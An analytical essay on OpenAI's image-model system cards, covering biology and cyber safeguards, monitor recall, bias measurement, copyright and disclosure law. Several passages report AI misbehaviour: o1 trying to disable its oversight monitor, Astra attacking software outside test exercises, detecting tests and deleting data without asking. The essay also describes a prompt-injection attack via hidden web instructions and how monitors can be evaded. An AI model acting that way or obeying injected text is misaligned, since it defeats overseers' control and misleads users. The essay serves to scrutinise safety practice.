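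| Biology result | A few pictures might help a novice | Below High |
| Biology safeguards | As if High | As if High |
| Cybersecurity | No test reported | Below High on language-model tests |
| AI self-improvement | No test reported | No test reported |

### The expert review of Images 2.0

OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biological toxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and judged a limited number of them accurate enough that they might help. DALL·E 3's weapons diagrams, by contrast, had contained scientific errors.

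This finding alone isn't enough for a High rating, because an accurate picture may leave out the steps where novices fail or repeat what is already in a textbook. Toxins also don't spread from person to person, so killing thousands of people with a toxin is harder than with a virus. OpenAI set its safeguards "as if this model were high capability in biology" as a precaution, not because of a measured score.

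OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or pictures, so the "limited cases" could be three out of 30 or three out of 3,000. It also doesn't say whether the pictures came from instant mode or thinking mode, so some of the accuracy may have come from web searches rather than the image model.

Better numbers might not have settled the question, because the threshold for High is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that it's unclear whether a model counts as High if it enables 0.01% of novices or only if it enables all of them.

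OpenAI had taken the same precaution with a text system. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI as saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The case for caution is at least as good for pictures. Overestimating the risk would deny some biology students a diagram, but OpenAI can't take back harmful pictures that people have already saved.

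### A biological policy for pictures

For Images 2.0, OpenAI adapted its existing policy on biological risk for images. It hasn't published the image version, but the ChatGPT agent card describes the rules for text. Those rules separate help with weapons, which has no likely legitimate use, from "dual-use" help, which could serve a vaccine developer as well as an attacker. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse help with weapons and never to give detailed, practical help with high-risk dual-use work. It classed general scientific explanations as low risk.

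If the policy for pictures follows the same lines, a textbook drawing of a virus entering a cell would be allowed, but a detailed guide to modifying the virus would not. Many pictures fall between these two, and a monitor has to assess how much practical help each one gives.

OpenAI uses its safety reasoning monitor to block both inputs and outputs that break this policy. Checking inputs matters because a user could upload a dangerous diagram and ask for a clearer version.

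### The test with 772 images

To test the monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images that "fell into this risk category". It found that the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar systems for text, but did not publish either figure.

If all 772 images broke the policy, OpenAI could use them to measure the monitor's recall but not its precision, because only harmless images can cause false alarms. Either the set also contained harmless images, or OpenAI calculated precision from other data.

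OpenAI did publish figures for the text safeguards in ChatGPT agent, which work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning monitor then checks whether the content is dangerous.

| Text safeguard in ChatGPT agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, on examples resembling ordinary use | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

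OpenAI doesn't say which text system it means when it calls the image monitor "comparable", and the text systems may have changed in the nine months between the two cards. The reasoning monitor is the closer match, since both have to judge danger and not just topic. If the image monitor had the reasoning monitor's recall, it would miss about 125 of 772 dangerous images, four times the roughly 31 it would miss with the topic classifier's recall.

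The monitor's recall in ordinary use is probably higher than 83.8%, because OpenAI chose difficult test examples, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI also accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content. Precision was 64.7%, so about one flag in three was wrong. If the image monitor were equally imprecise on borderline pictures, it would block a lot of legitimate teaching material.

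A printed recall figure would have been informative, because with 772 dangerous images and a recall of around 84%, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points either way. But the set is too small to show the reliability OpenAI says it needs. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said neither 99% nor "one in 100,000" performance would be sufficient for biological misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Even if the monitor caught all 772 images, the test would show with 95% confidence only that its miss rate was no higher than about 0.4%, or one in 258.

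Heidecke also said that people and enforcement systems must quickly find whatever escapes automatic detection. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used the same account checks as for its text models. Reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology look for misuse alongside human reviewers, and they now also receive the image monitor's findings. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which both image cards refer to, a blocked response triggers an automated review, and a human one when needed.

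These checks suit the threat OpenAI has in mind. In its work on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to use the model for weeks or months to cause serious harm. If a monitor catches 83.8% of dangerous pictures and its misses are independent, the chance that five dangerous pictures all get through is 0.162^5, or about one in 9,000. Even a mediocre monitor would therefore soon draw attention to such a user. The calculation fails if the attacker finds a trick that works every time, because the misses are then no longer independent. Reviewers would have to notice the pattern in some other way.

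### How Images 2.5 answered exam questions

OpenAI gave Images 2.5 questions from tests it already used for language models. It told the model to draw a picture containing its written reasoning and a final answer, then graded only the final answer by each test's existing criteria. Neither version of the model, Sunburst or Flare, crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI doesn't name the tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers another model, shows the kind of biology tests OpenAI had available that autumn, including questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting in virology. An image model would need to draw only a few letters to answer some of these, while an open-ended question might need a paragraph.

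This method has advantages over the expert review. OpenAI can give the same questions to each new generator and compare the results with those of language models whose abilities it knows better. The results also don't depend on one person's opinion of a picture. Asking for written reasoning is a fairer test than asking for a bare answer, since language models often do better on hard questions when they work through the steps first.

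It's less clear that drawing the reasoning steps helps an image model. If the model produces a picture in sequence, as GPT-4o's generator did, the reasoning can guide the answer drawn after it, but in a diffusion model both would take shape together. OpenAI doesn't say how Images 2.5 generates pictures. Either way, a picture can fit far less reasoning than a language model can write.

The score also depends on how accurately the model draws text. If the model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but garbled one in ten of those answers when drawing them, it would score 54. OpenAI could estimate this loss by giving the model the correct answers to copy into an image, but it reports no such check. The score is therefore better read as a minimum for the model's knowledge.

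Safety training could lower the score further. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o without refusals, but it doesn't say whether it did the same with Images 2.5. A model trained to turn dangerous requests into harmless pictures might score lower for doing so, and its score would then understate what it could do for someone who got around that training.

### The value of a diagram

The tests for Images 2.5 use exam questions to measure the model's knowledge. They don't measure whether its infographics could help a novice, which had worried the expert who reviewed Images 2.0. A model that failed every biology question could still make a helpful infographic if the user supplied the facts and the model was good at layout, labels and copying text.

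OpenAI says those skills improved in Images 2.5, listing better infographic accuracy and layout among its advances, but doesn't report repeating the expert review. It also gives no results for Images 2.0 on the new tests, although it used that model as the baseline for its content-policy tests. So "below High" doesn't mean that Images 2.5 is less dangerous than Images 2.0, which OpenAI never measured against the threshold. Images 2.5 may well draw more useful diagrams.

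OpenAI could measure the value of a diagram without a large experiment on novices. For each hazardous request, it could collect a text answer and a picture from the same system and ask several experts which a beginner could follow more easily. The tests of knowledge would be enough if the experts saw no difference, but if they preferred the pictures, OpenAI would know that its text ratings understate the risk.

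### A text model and an image model together

People usually use the image model together with a language model, which in ChatGPT can take their request, plan the picture and pass the instructions on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months before the Images 2.5 card, says the company is treating all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. An image model that fails a biology test could still draw a picture from instructions written by a language model with much more knowledge of biology.

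The language model's own safeguards should stop most dangerous requests before an image is generated. But a text-only monitor can't detect words inside an image, which OpenAI's image-specific policy covers. Keeping the biological safeguards would therefore make sense even if OpenAI were certain that Images 2.5 was below High, though OpenAI describes this decision only as a "precautionary approach".

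The combined system also needs testing the most. OpenAI says it tested the model's responses through its "native image modality", which suggests that it tested the image model alone. That is the right way to measure what the image model can produce by itself, but OpenAI would have to test the language model, web search and image model together to find out what a ChatGPT user could get.

### From an exemption to a cybersecurity test

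In April 2026, OpenAI didn't test for cybersecurity or AI self-improvement risks. It said it had no evidence of meaningful risk in either area because image models can't create and run code in a way that would let someone scale up cyberattacks or help AI improve itself. In September, it repeated this argument only for self-improvement and tested Images 2.5 for cybersecurity risk, without explaining the change.

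The old argument was weaker than it looked, because a language model can't run code by itself either. It writes code, and a person or another program runs it. An image model that can draw dense text can also draw code, and ordinary software can turn the picture back into text. Hackers could get code this way, although an image model is a poor tool for it because language models write code directly.

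Still, it would have been surprising if Images 2.5 had reached High. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes, the High level for cybersecurity requires "automating" attacks. An attack usually takes many steps, and the attacker has to adjust to the results along the way. In one test of ChatGPT agent, the model had to gain greater access rights on a computer system, and it failed even with hints. A model that answers with a single picture can't attempt that kind of test, so OpenAI presumably used questions with fixed answers. Passing those wouldn't show that a model could carry out an attack.

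The more serious cyber risk came from OpenAI's other models. A week before the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nobody with access to such a model would need an image generator to draw code in a picture. The Images 2.5 test probably took little effort, and it gave OpenAI a result where it had relied on an argument, but we can learn little from it about how anyone would attack a computer.

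### The missing scores and Images 2.6

OpenAI publishes no scores for any of these assessments and doesn't say why. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the prompts, images and policy text, but a poor explanation for leaving out the image monitor's recall and precision. OpenAI published both figures for ChatGPT agent's monitors, even though it withheld some details of that product's safeguards because they might help attackers.

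OpenAI has a better excuse for withholding the exam scores, because a low score might reflect bad lettering and readers could mistake it for proof that the model knows no biology. But OpenAI could have explained this in a sentence. Without the scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether Images 2.5 came close to the High threshold or got almost everything wrong, and the next generator's result will be just as hard to interpret.

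In the September card, OpenAI also stopped giving the size of the monitor's test set. The company says only that it developed a set of images and again found recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems.

OpenAI published its next image card, for Images 2.6, in November 2026. In a one-line summary, OpenAI mentions safety evaluations and safeguards but not biology or cybersecurity, so it's unclear from the summary whether the company repeated the tests or kept the biological precautions. OpenAI has a reason to do both because the new model can make GIFs. An animation can show the order of steps and how to carry them out, and a test that grades one written answer in a still picture wouldn't measure how much that helps.

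## How do these cards differ from OpenAI's language-model cards?

OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public language model, on 3 September 2026, and the card for Images 2.5 five days later. The main part of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly 30,000 words, about 15 times as many as the Images 2.5 card. Much of the extra length concerns whether the model might act against its users' wishes, which OpenAI hasn't tested in any of its generators.

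OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of the results for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for the previous model. Images 2.5 didn't get this test, which makes sense because an image generator has no files to delete.

The table sets five of the generator cards next to language-model cards from around the same time.

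| Card | Length | Training data | Named outside testers | Severe-harm tests | Deception or autonomy tests | Content tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 60 pages | General | Individuals and an organisation | Yes | Yes | Model |
| DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | 22 pages | General | 16 people | Weapons only | No | Model and filters |
| o1 (December 2024) | Dozens of pages | General | Several organisations | Yes | Yes | Model |
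| Sora (December 2024) | About 4,000 words | General, with one supplier named | 20 people and Scale AI | No | No | Filters |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Dozens of pages | General | Several organisations | Yes | Yes | Model |
| 4o image generation (March 2025) | 13 pages | None | Scale AI | No new ones | No | Filters, with and without chat refusals |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Dozens of pages | General | Several organisations | Yes | Yes | Model |
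| Sora 2 (September 2025) | About 2,000 words | General | None | No | No | Filters |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Nearly 30,000 words | One sentence | Five organisations | Yes | Yes | Model |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | About 2,000 words | General | None | Biology and cybersecurity | No | Model and filters |

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, is a language model, but its card resembles the DALL·E 3 card much more than the GPT-4 one. This is probably because in both cases OpenAI was adding pictures to a language model it had already tested. The GPT-4V card, published eight days before the DALL·E 3 card, is short and deals largely with people in photographs, including whether the model would identify them or guess at their character from their looks.

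### Testing a model and testing a product

OpenAI ran Astra's content tests with the surrounding filters switched off, to check that the model behaves well by itself. For the generators, it mostly measured whether the filters stop forbidden pictures. Astra's scores would therefore still apply if every filter failed. The 99.1% safe-output rate of Images 2.0 depends on its filters, since the model by itself drew a forbidden picture for 22% of the same prompts.

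The Astra card also includes results on needless refusals, and a separate set of results for users under 18 that covers subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 have neither, although teenagers can also use ChatGPT's image generator. OpenAI prints Astra's biology scores next to the thresholds, but says only that Images 2.5 fell below the High threshold in biology.

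Tests for deception began to matter once language models could carry out long tasks by themselves. Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, tested o1 before its release in December 2024. In 5% of runs of one experiment, the model tried to switch off a mechanism that monitored it. Sora's card came out four days after o1's, but Sora could only generate videos and could not carry out such tasks.

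Leaving out all such tests is harder to justify for the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which searches the web before it draws. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could hide instructions on a web page, for instance to put a false phone number on every poster for a certain charity. Astra resisted prompt injection 99.79% of the time in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, but OpenAI reports no such test for Images 2.0. The language model that does the searching may have passed one, but the card doesn't identify that model.

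### Training data and outside testers

Neither kind of card has much on training data. The Astra card has one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering, partly to reduce personal information. The image card from the same week is slightly more detailed, listing public material from the internet and material from partners, users, trainers and researchers. But OpenAI used almost the same words for Sora 2 and GPT-5, so readers can't tell from them how an image model's training data differs from a language model's.

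The first Sora card gives the most detail on training data in the series. It mentions standard machine-learning datasets, web crawls and a partnership with the picture agency Shutterstock and its video library, Pond5. It doesn't settle whether Sora learned from YouTube videos. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said she wasn't sure when the Wall Street Journal asked her in March 2024. The 4o addendum and the Images 2.0 card contain nothing on training data.

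OpenAI has also become less open about who tests its generators. It thanked 16 outside testers of DALL·E 3 by name. One was Dan Kaszeta, a specialist in chemical weapons, so readers can see that the testers included someone qualified to judge a drawing of a nerve agent. For Sora, OpenAI named 20 people from a group that worked in nine countries and tested more than 15,000 generations. For 4o image generation, it named only Scale AI, a data company, and its own network of testers. For Sora 2, it mentioned only the network. For Images 2.0, it mentioned one bioweapons expert, who may have had good reasons for staying anonymous. The Images 2.5 card mentions no outside testers.

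The language-model cards went from naming individuals to naming organisations, which is an improvement because OpenAI also prints what the organisations found, including results unfavourable to OpenAI. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and still did so in 2 of 500 under clearer rules against using the internet. Apollo Research, which had three days for its testing, warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't strong evidence because the model so often detected that it was being tested.

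No generator card contains an outside group's own results. Such results would have been useful for Sora 2. NewsGuard tested the generator after its launch and found that it made videos for 16 of 20 false claims. OpenAI could have invited a similar group to run that test before the launch and published the results in the card.

### Why bias needs its own test

A content filter checks one picture at a time, so it can't detect bias that shows up only in a count across many pictures. If a model draws 20 doctors and all of them are men, the filter will pass all 20, because none of the pictures breaks a rule on its own.

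OpenAI has measured bias in language models too, but more narrowly. The cards for o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 include results from BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer them, and the test checks whether the model answers that it can't tell or relies on a stereotype. The Astra card has no section on bias.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried to reduce bias by rewriting requests. If a user didn't specify a person's appearance, ChatGPT could add details such as sex and ethnicity, so that a request for a veterinarian produced a wider range of people. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to do this but left out the slower second rewriting step, so its internal score for good rewriting rose only from 60.8 to 64.0.

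Rewriting also had odd side effects. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park, the park changed as well as the man. Describing a guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist next to him Asian too, while describing him as African had no such effect. In another case, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a request about tiny potato kings.

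Adding details to a prompt also couldn't help when the prompt already included the relevant one. DALL·E 3 often drew blind people with covered eyes and deaf people with covered ears, and adding a nationality or hair colour wouldn't have changed that.

### Mostly women, or 86% men?

DALL·E 3 drew mostly women by default in 2023, but when OpenAI tested it again for the 4o addendum, 86% of the people it drew were male. Both results can be true because the first comes from early users' requests and the second from test prompts for a single person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor".

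Suppose a model draws women in 80% of portraits but in only 10% of pictures of people at work. If four in five requests are for portraits and the rest are for people at work, women make up 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66% of the people. If only one in 20 is for a portrait, women make up 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5% of the people drawn by the same model. The addendum contains a real example of this effect. With prompts for groups, such as three construction workers, women made up 35% of the people DALL·E 3 drew, instead of 14%.

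The rewriting complicates the comparison. In the 2025 test, OpenAI ran DALL·E 3 through a chat model, which should have been adding variety to these vague prompts. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had since weakened or removed the instructions to do this. If the chat model was still adding variety, 86% male and 90% white are poor results for OpenAI's main remedy. If the instructions had been weakened or removed, 4o beat a version of DALL·E 3 with weaker protection or none.

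### How OpenAI measured variety

OpenAI measured more than the overall split, because a model could draw equal numbers of men and women by making every doctor male and every nurse female. It therefore ran each prompt 20 times and also reported the share of prompts that produced both sexes at least once, along with Shannon entropy, which is 0 if everyone belongs to one class and 1 if all classes are equally common.

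| Prompts | Model | Male | Female | Prompts that produced both | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | DALL·E 3 | 86% | 14% | 35% | 0.17 |
| One person | 4o image generation | 79% | 21% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Groups | DALL·E 3 | 61% | 35% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Groups | 4o image generation | 56% | 44% | 100% | 0.95 |

(The shares for DALL·E 3's groups add up to 96%, although OpenAI says it scaled all the figures to 100%.)

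The first entropy figure looks like a mistake. For two classes with shares p and 1 − p, the formula is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With p = 0.86, this gives 0.19 + 0.40, or about 0.58, which is more than three times the 0.17 that OpenAI reports. The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated the entropy of each prompt separately and then took the average. Here is one set of 100 prompts that would produce all of its figures for DALL·E 3:

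| Number of prompts | Women in 20 pictures | Entropy of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.61 |

Women appear in 275 of the 2,000 pictures, or 14%. Thirty-five of the 100 prompts produce both sexes. Each of the other 65 always produces the same sex and so has zero entropy. The average entropy is (30 × 0.47 + 5 × 0.61) ÷ 100, or 0.17.

If OpenAI used this method, the gap between the pooled entropy and the reported figure shows how much the prompt determines the sex of the person drawn. For DALL·E 3, the two figures are 0.58 and 0.17, so the prompt accounts for about 71% of the pooled entropy. For 4o, they are 0.74 and 0.27, so the prompt accounts for about 64%. The newer model drew more women, but the person's sex depended on the prompt almost as much as it did with DALL·E 3.

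The share of prompts that produce both sexes is a lenient measure. A model that draws a man 19 times out of 20 still has a 64% chance of drawing at least one woman in 20 tries, and would then count as varied for that prompt, even though nearly everyone who asks for a single picture would get a man.

Averages can also hide declines for particular groups. OpenAI concludes that 4o is less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its measures. In single-person pictures, the white share fell from 90% to 67% and the black share rose from zero to 19%. But the East Asian share fell from 7% to 2%, and in group pictures it fell from 13% to 4%. After rounding, both models' results show 0% for Southeast Asian people and for people with very dark skin.

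Pushing for variety can also cause errors. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it had drawn German soldiers of the Nazi era as people of colour. OpenAI tested for this kind of error with prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expected no variety. DALL·E 3 matched the expected appearance 92% of the time, and 4o 97%. This test is a useful check on the other results, because a model could get a perfect entropy score by choosing everyone's race and sex at random.

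OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would work to improve balance in the coming months. The cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 have no section on bias, so readers can't tell whether the 79% has gone up or down. The Images 2.5 card has a row for hateful content, but that covers pictures that are offensive on their own.

### Body image

OpenAI warned that DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who fit conventional ideals of beauty, which could make viewers unhappy with their own bodies and make other body types less visible. Its examples include a runner, an overweight man eating salad and three women climbing stairs. OpenAI didn't measure how common the problem was.

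In the Sora card, OpenAI mentions body image only under future work, where it adds that "overcorrections can be equally harmful". Later cards cover neither body image nor age. OpenAI had noticed that the people in DALL·E 3's images looked young, but it tested 4o only for sex, race and skin tone. The omission of age, at least, would be fairly easy to fix, because OpenAI could run an age classifier on the same 20 pictures per prompt.

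### Artists' styles and copyright

DALL·E 3 could imitate some artists if a prompt included their names. After complaints from artists, OpenAI made the system refuse requests for the style of a living artist and kept a blocklist of names. For Sora, OpenAI rewrote such requests instead, while defending the "very long tradition" of building on other artists' styles. For 4o, OpenAI went back to refusing. Users can tell from a refusal that there is a rule, but after a silent rewrite they may not know why their video is in a different style.

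OpenAI published no score for any of these measures. As with public figures, users can get around a list of names, here by describing a painter's brushwork instead of naming the painter.

Within a day of 4o's launch, ChatGPT users began turning family photographs and famous news pictures into scenes that looked like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Sam Altman made one his profile picture. OpenAI told reporters that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles", a distinction that doesn't appear in the addendum. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed many of its best-known films, was still alive at 84, so users could get his style by naming the studio but not by naming him.

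OpenAI's distinction between a living painter's style and a studio's makes little sense for a studio that the public associates closely with one man. Whatever concern led OpenAI to protect a living painter applies just as well to a living director. OpenAI does have a reasonable case for treating studios differently, since hundreds of people work on an animated film and American copyright law protects particular works and characters rather than a style. But the law doesn't protect an individual painter's style either, and OpenAI chose to do so anyway.

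Many critics cared more about whether OpenAI had trained the model on Ghibli's films, which is a separate legal question from whether the model may imitate them. The addendum has no section on training data, so readers can't use it to answer the training question.

The DALL·E 3 card advises commercial users to check pictures carefully for copyright problems. OpenAI said it altered or refused some requests but couldn't anticipate every case, partly because some ordinary objects are closely associated with a brand. For Sora, it customised a GPT model to detect other companies' material, among other things, but reported no results.

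The Sora 2 card doesn't discuss copyright, which became one of the biggest disputes about the product. At launch, users could make videos of well-known characters unless the owners had opted out. Three days later, Altman promised rights holders more control, closer to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses. OpenAI had to settle its policy on characters before the launch, so the card could have explained it. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 have no section on artists or copyright.

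### Have the cards become thinner?

OpenAI's image cards clearly cover less than they used to, though OpenAI now measures some things better. The DALL·E 3 card covers bias, body image, artists' styles, copyright and training data, and it names its testers. The Images 2.0 card does none of this. But the DALL·E 3 card is often vague about numbers, while the Images 2.0 card gives exact counts for each layer of filters and the Images 2.5 card includes significance tests.

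The 4o card can reasonably be short because it is an addendum to the full GPT-4o card, which gives the background, and it covers only what OpenAI calls "marginal risks", meaning those that the new feature adds. That reason doesn't apply to Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, which have cards of their own. OpenAI says their safeguards build on earlier ones, so it needn't describe every filter again. But it can't rely on earlier test results in the same way, because a new model can have new defaults, and the 4o figures on race and sex don't show who appears when Images 2.5 draws a doctor.

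The public criticism has been about language models. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for developers, without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing safety tests, and that publishing them is voluntary. The following month Johannes Heidecke defended the decision, arguing that GPT-4.1 added no new kind of input or output and wasn't more intelligent than o3, so it raised different safety issues from a frontier model. OpenAI also opened a web page to post safety scores for its models between releases.

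Heidecke's test makes sense for dangerous abilities, but it would miss most of what the early image cards covered. Images 1.5, which seems to have no card, added no new kind of output, but it could have changed how the people it draws look by default, which artists it imitates and how well it copies a face.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large companies must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much computing it used to train its image models, so outsiders can't tell whether Images 2.5 is covered. A generator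 made by further training a frontier language model might be covered, because the law counts the earlier training too. A separate model that only makes pictures might not be general enough to qualify.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are more likely than California's to cover image generators. The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's, and explicitly include models that turn text into images or video. But the AI Act doesn't require a public system card. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, also need safety assessments, but these go mainly to the regulator.

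The training-data summary could be more useful to an artist than anything in the cards, since the Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. Another Californian law, AB 2013, has required a public summary of training data since January 2026, including whether the data contains copyrighted material. It applies to image generators of any size. (The rules on marking AI-generated pictures are separate from all of these.)

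None of these laws requires OpenAI to publish how often its model draws doctors as women, but the voluntary commitments it signed at the White House in July 2023 come closer. The companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including a discussion of effects on fairness and bias. The promise applied to image generators more powerful than DALL·E 2 and was to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. OpenAI kept it for DALL·E 3 and 4o image generation, but the cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't discuss these effects.
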